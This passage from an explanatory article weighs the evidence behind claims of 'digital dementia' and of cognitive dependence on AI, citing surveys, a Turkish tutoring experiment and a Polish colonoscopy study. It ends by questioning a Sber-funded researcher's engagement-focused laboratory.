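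The German psychiatrist Manfred Spitzer made the label "digital dementia" famous with a 2012 book of that name, and it has since entered medical journals. In *The problem of digital overload*, an article for Russian neurologists and psychiatrists about young people's cognitive impairments, Shavlovskaya (2025) cites several papers with the term in their titles. Other papers cited there concern Recognan, a brand of the drug citicoline, including one about treating university students and teachers. Doctors should first agree on how to define and recognise the condition; otherwise they may prescribe medicines to people who need more sleep and fewer notifications.

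The psychiatrist Alexey Vilkov rejects the idea that gadgets threaten everyone with early dementia. The Siberian news site VSE42.RU reported in September 2026 that he distinguishes true dementia, which he describes as a severe neurodegenerative disease of ageing, from the "digital" kind. According to the same article, 86 per cent of people aged 16 to 28 have noticed problems with their memory or concentration. However, almost anyone can remember forgetting a name, and the figure does not show that young people forget more than their parents did at the same age.

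Alexander Maksimenko, a professor of social sciences at HSE University, considers the central question to be whether a person who gave up his smartphone tomorrow would regain his earlier abilities. In *Мозг на аутсорсинге* (The Outsourced Brain), a November 2026 interview with the newspaper *Kommersant*, he pointed to evidence of functional adaptation, in which the brain works differently without changing its physical structure. To show lasting decline, researchers would have to follow people for years and test them again after they had cut down their use. Žnidarič and colleagues note a lack of long-term studies, especially of adults and professionals.

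They do discuss how a lasting effect might arise. Mental effort over a lifetime is thought to build "cognitive reserve", which helps the brain cope with ageing and disease, and people who leave too much of that effort to machines might build less of it. This is still a theory, and the available evidence from older adults suggests the opposite. In 2025 Jared Benge and Michael Scullin pooled 57 studies with more than 400,000 participants and found that those who used digital technology were less likely to have cognitive impairment. Healthy people probably find computers easier to use, which would explain part of the result. The result also doesn't cover a generation that grew up with smartphones, but it is hard to reconcile with a general epidemic of digital dementia.

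### Dependence on AI

The evidence on AI is newer and weaker. All 22 AI papers in the 2026 review tested people at a single point in time, though two also had parts that lasted weeks. The AI papers relied even more heavily on self-reports than the older research did.

One of the best-known studies is a 2025 survey by Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft. They asked 319 people who used generative AI at work at least weekly to describe how they had used it to create content, find information or get advice. The researchers did not assign anyone to use AI or go without it, although the news site Zerkalo called the study an experiment. About 36 per cent of participants mentioned deliberately thinking critically to avoid mistakes, and many admitted trusting answers without checking them. Those more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those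 more confident in their own skills reported more.

This suggests that people check AI's answers less when they trust them more, which is unsurprising and sometimes reasonable, as with a routine email. It does not show that anyone's ability to think has declined. It also does not show that people with poor attention become more dependent on AI, as the last step of the argument requires. To test this, researchers would have to measure attention first and then see who came to rely on AI.

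There is better evidence for the reverse effect, that using AI makes people do worse without it. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school pupils in Turkey. Pupils who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better during practice than pupils without one, but 17 per cent worse in a later exam that none of them could use it for. A version that gave hints designed by teachers largely removed this harm. In Poland, a 2025 study found that experienced doctors who had become used to AI assistance detected precancerous growths in 22.4 per cent of colonoscopies done without it, down from 28.4 per cent before it was introduced. The Polish study was not a randomised experiment, so something else may have caused the drop. Both results concern particular skills that people stopped practising, and the Turkish one suggests that the tool's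 design matters as much as its use.

No named scientist is confirmed to have directly criticized Kurpatov's claims about technology, and no reply from him is confirmed either. Vilkov and Maksimenko were discussing digital dementia in general.

### Warning the public and advising the bank

Kurpatov warns people about technology that captures their attention, but he also guides research for Sber, a company that wants more of their attention. Sber says one of the laboratory's products, the "Digital Avatar Model", "increases customer interaction". Another is called "Emotional Glue Methodology". Sber also develops AI, and the laboratory's web page lists several AI centres alongside the laboratory.

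The two roles are compatible in principle. Designing better screens requires studying how they affect people, and a personalised banking app could save attention by letting a customer pay her bill in half a minute and put the phone away. Kurpatov defended the laboratory in 2019 on the grounds that people expected "more personalised service". He also gave his warning openly, at the bank's own event, which its chief executive chaired.

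But saving users time and increasing their interaction often require different app designs, especially in shopping or entertainment, where a longer visit usually means more sales. Kurpatov could show which he recommends by publishing some of the laboratory's advice, such as an instance of it telling a business unit to send fewer notifications even though customers were responding to them, but no such instance is confirmed.
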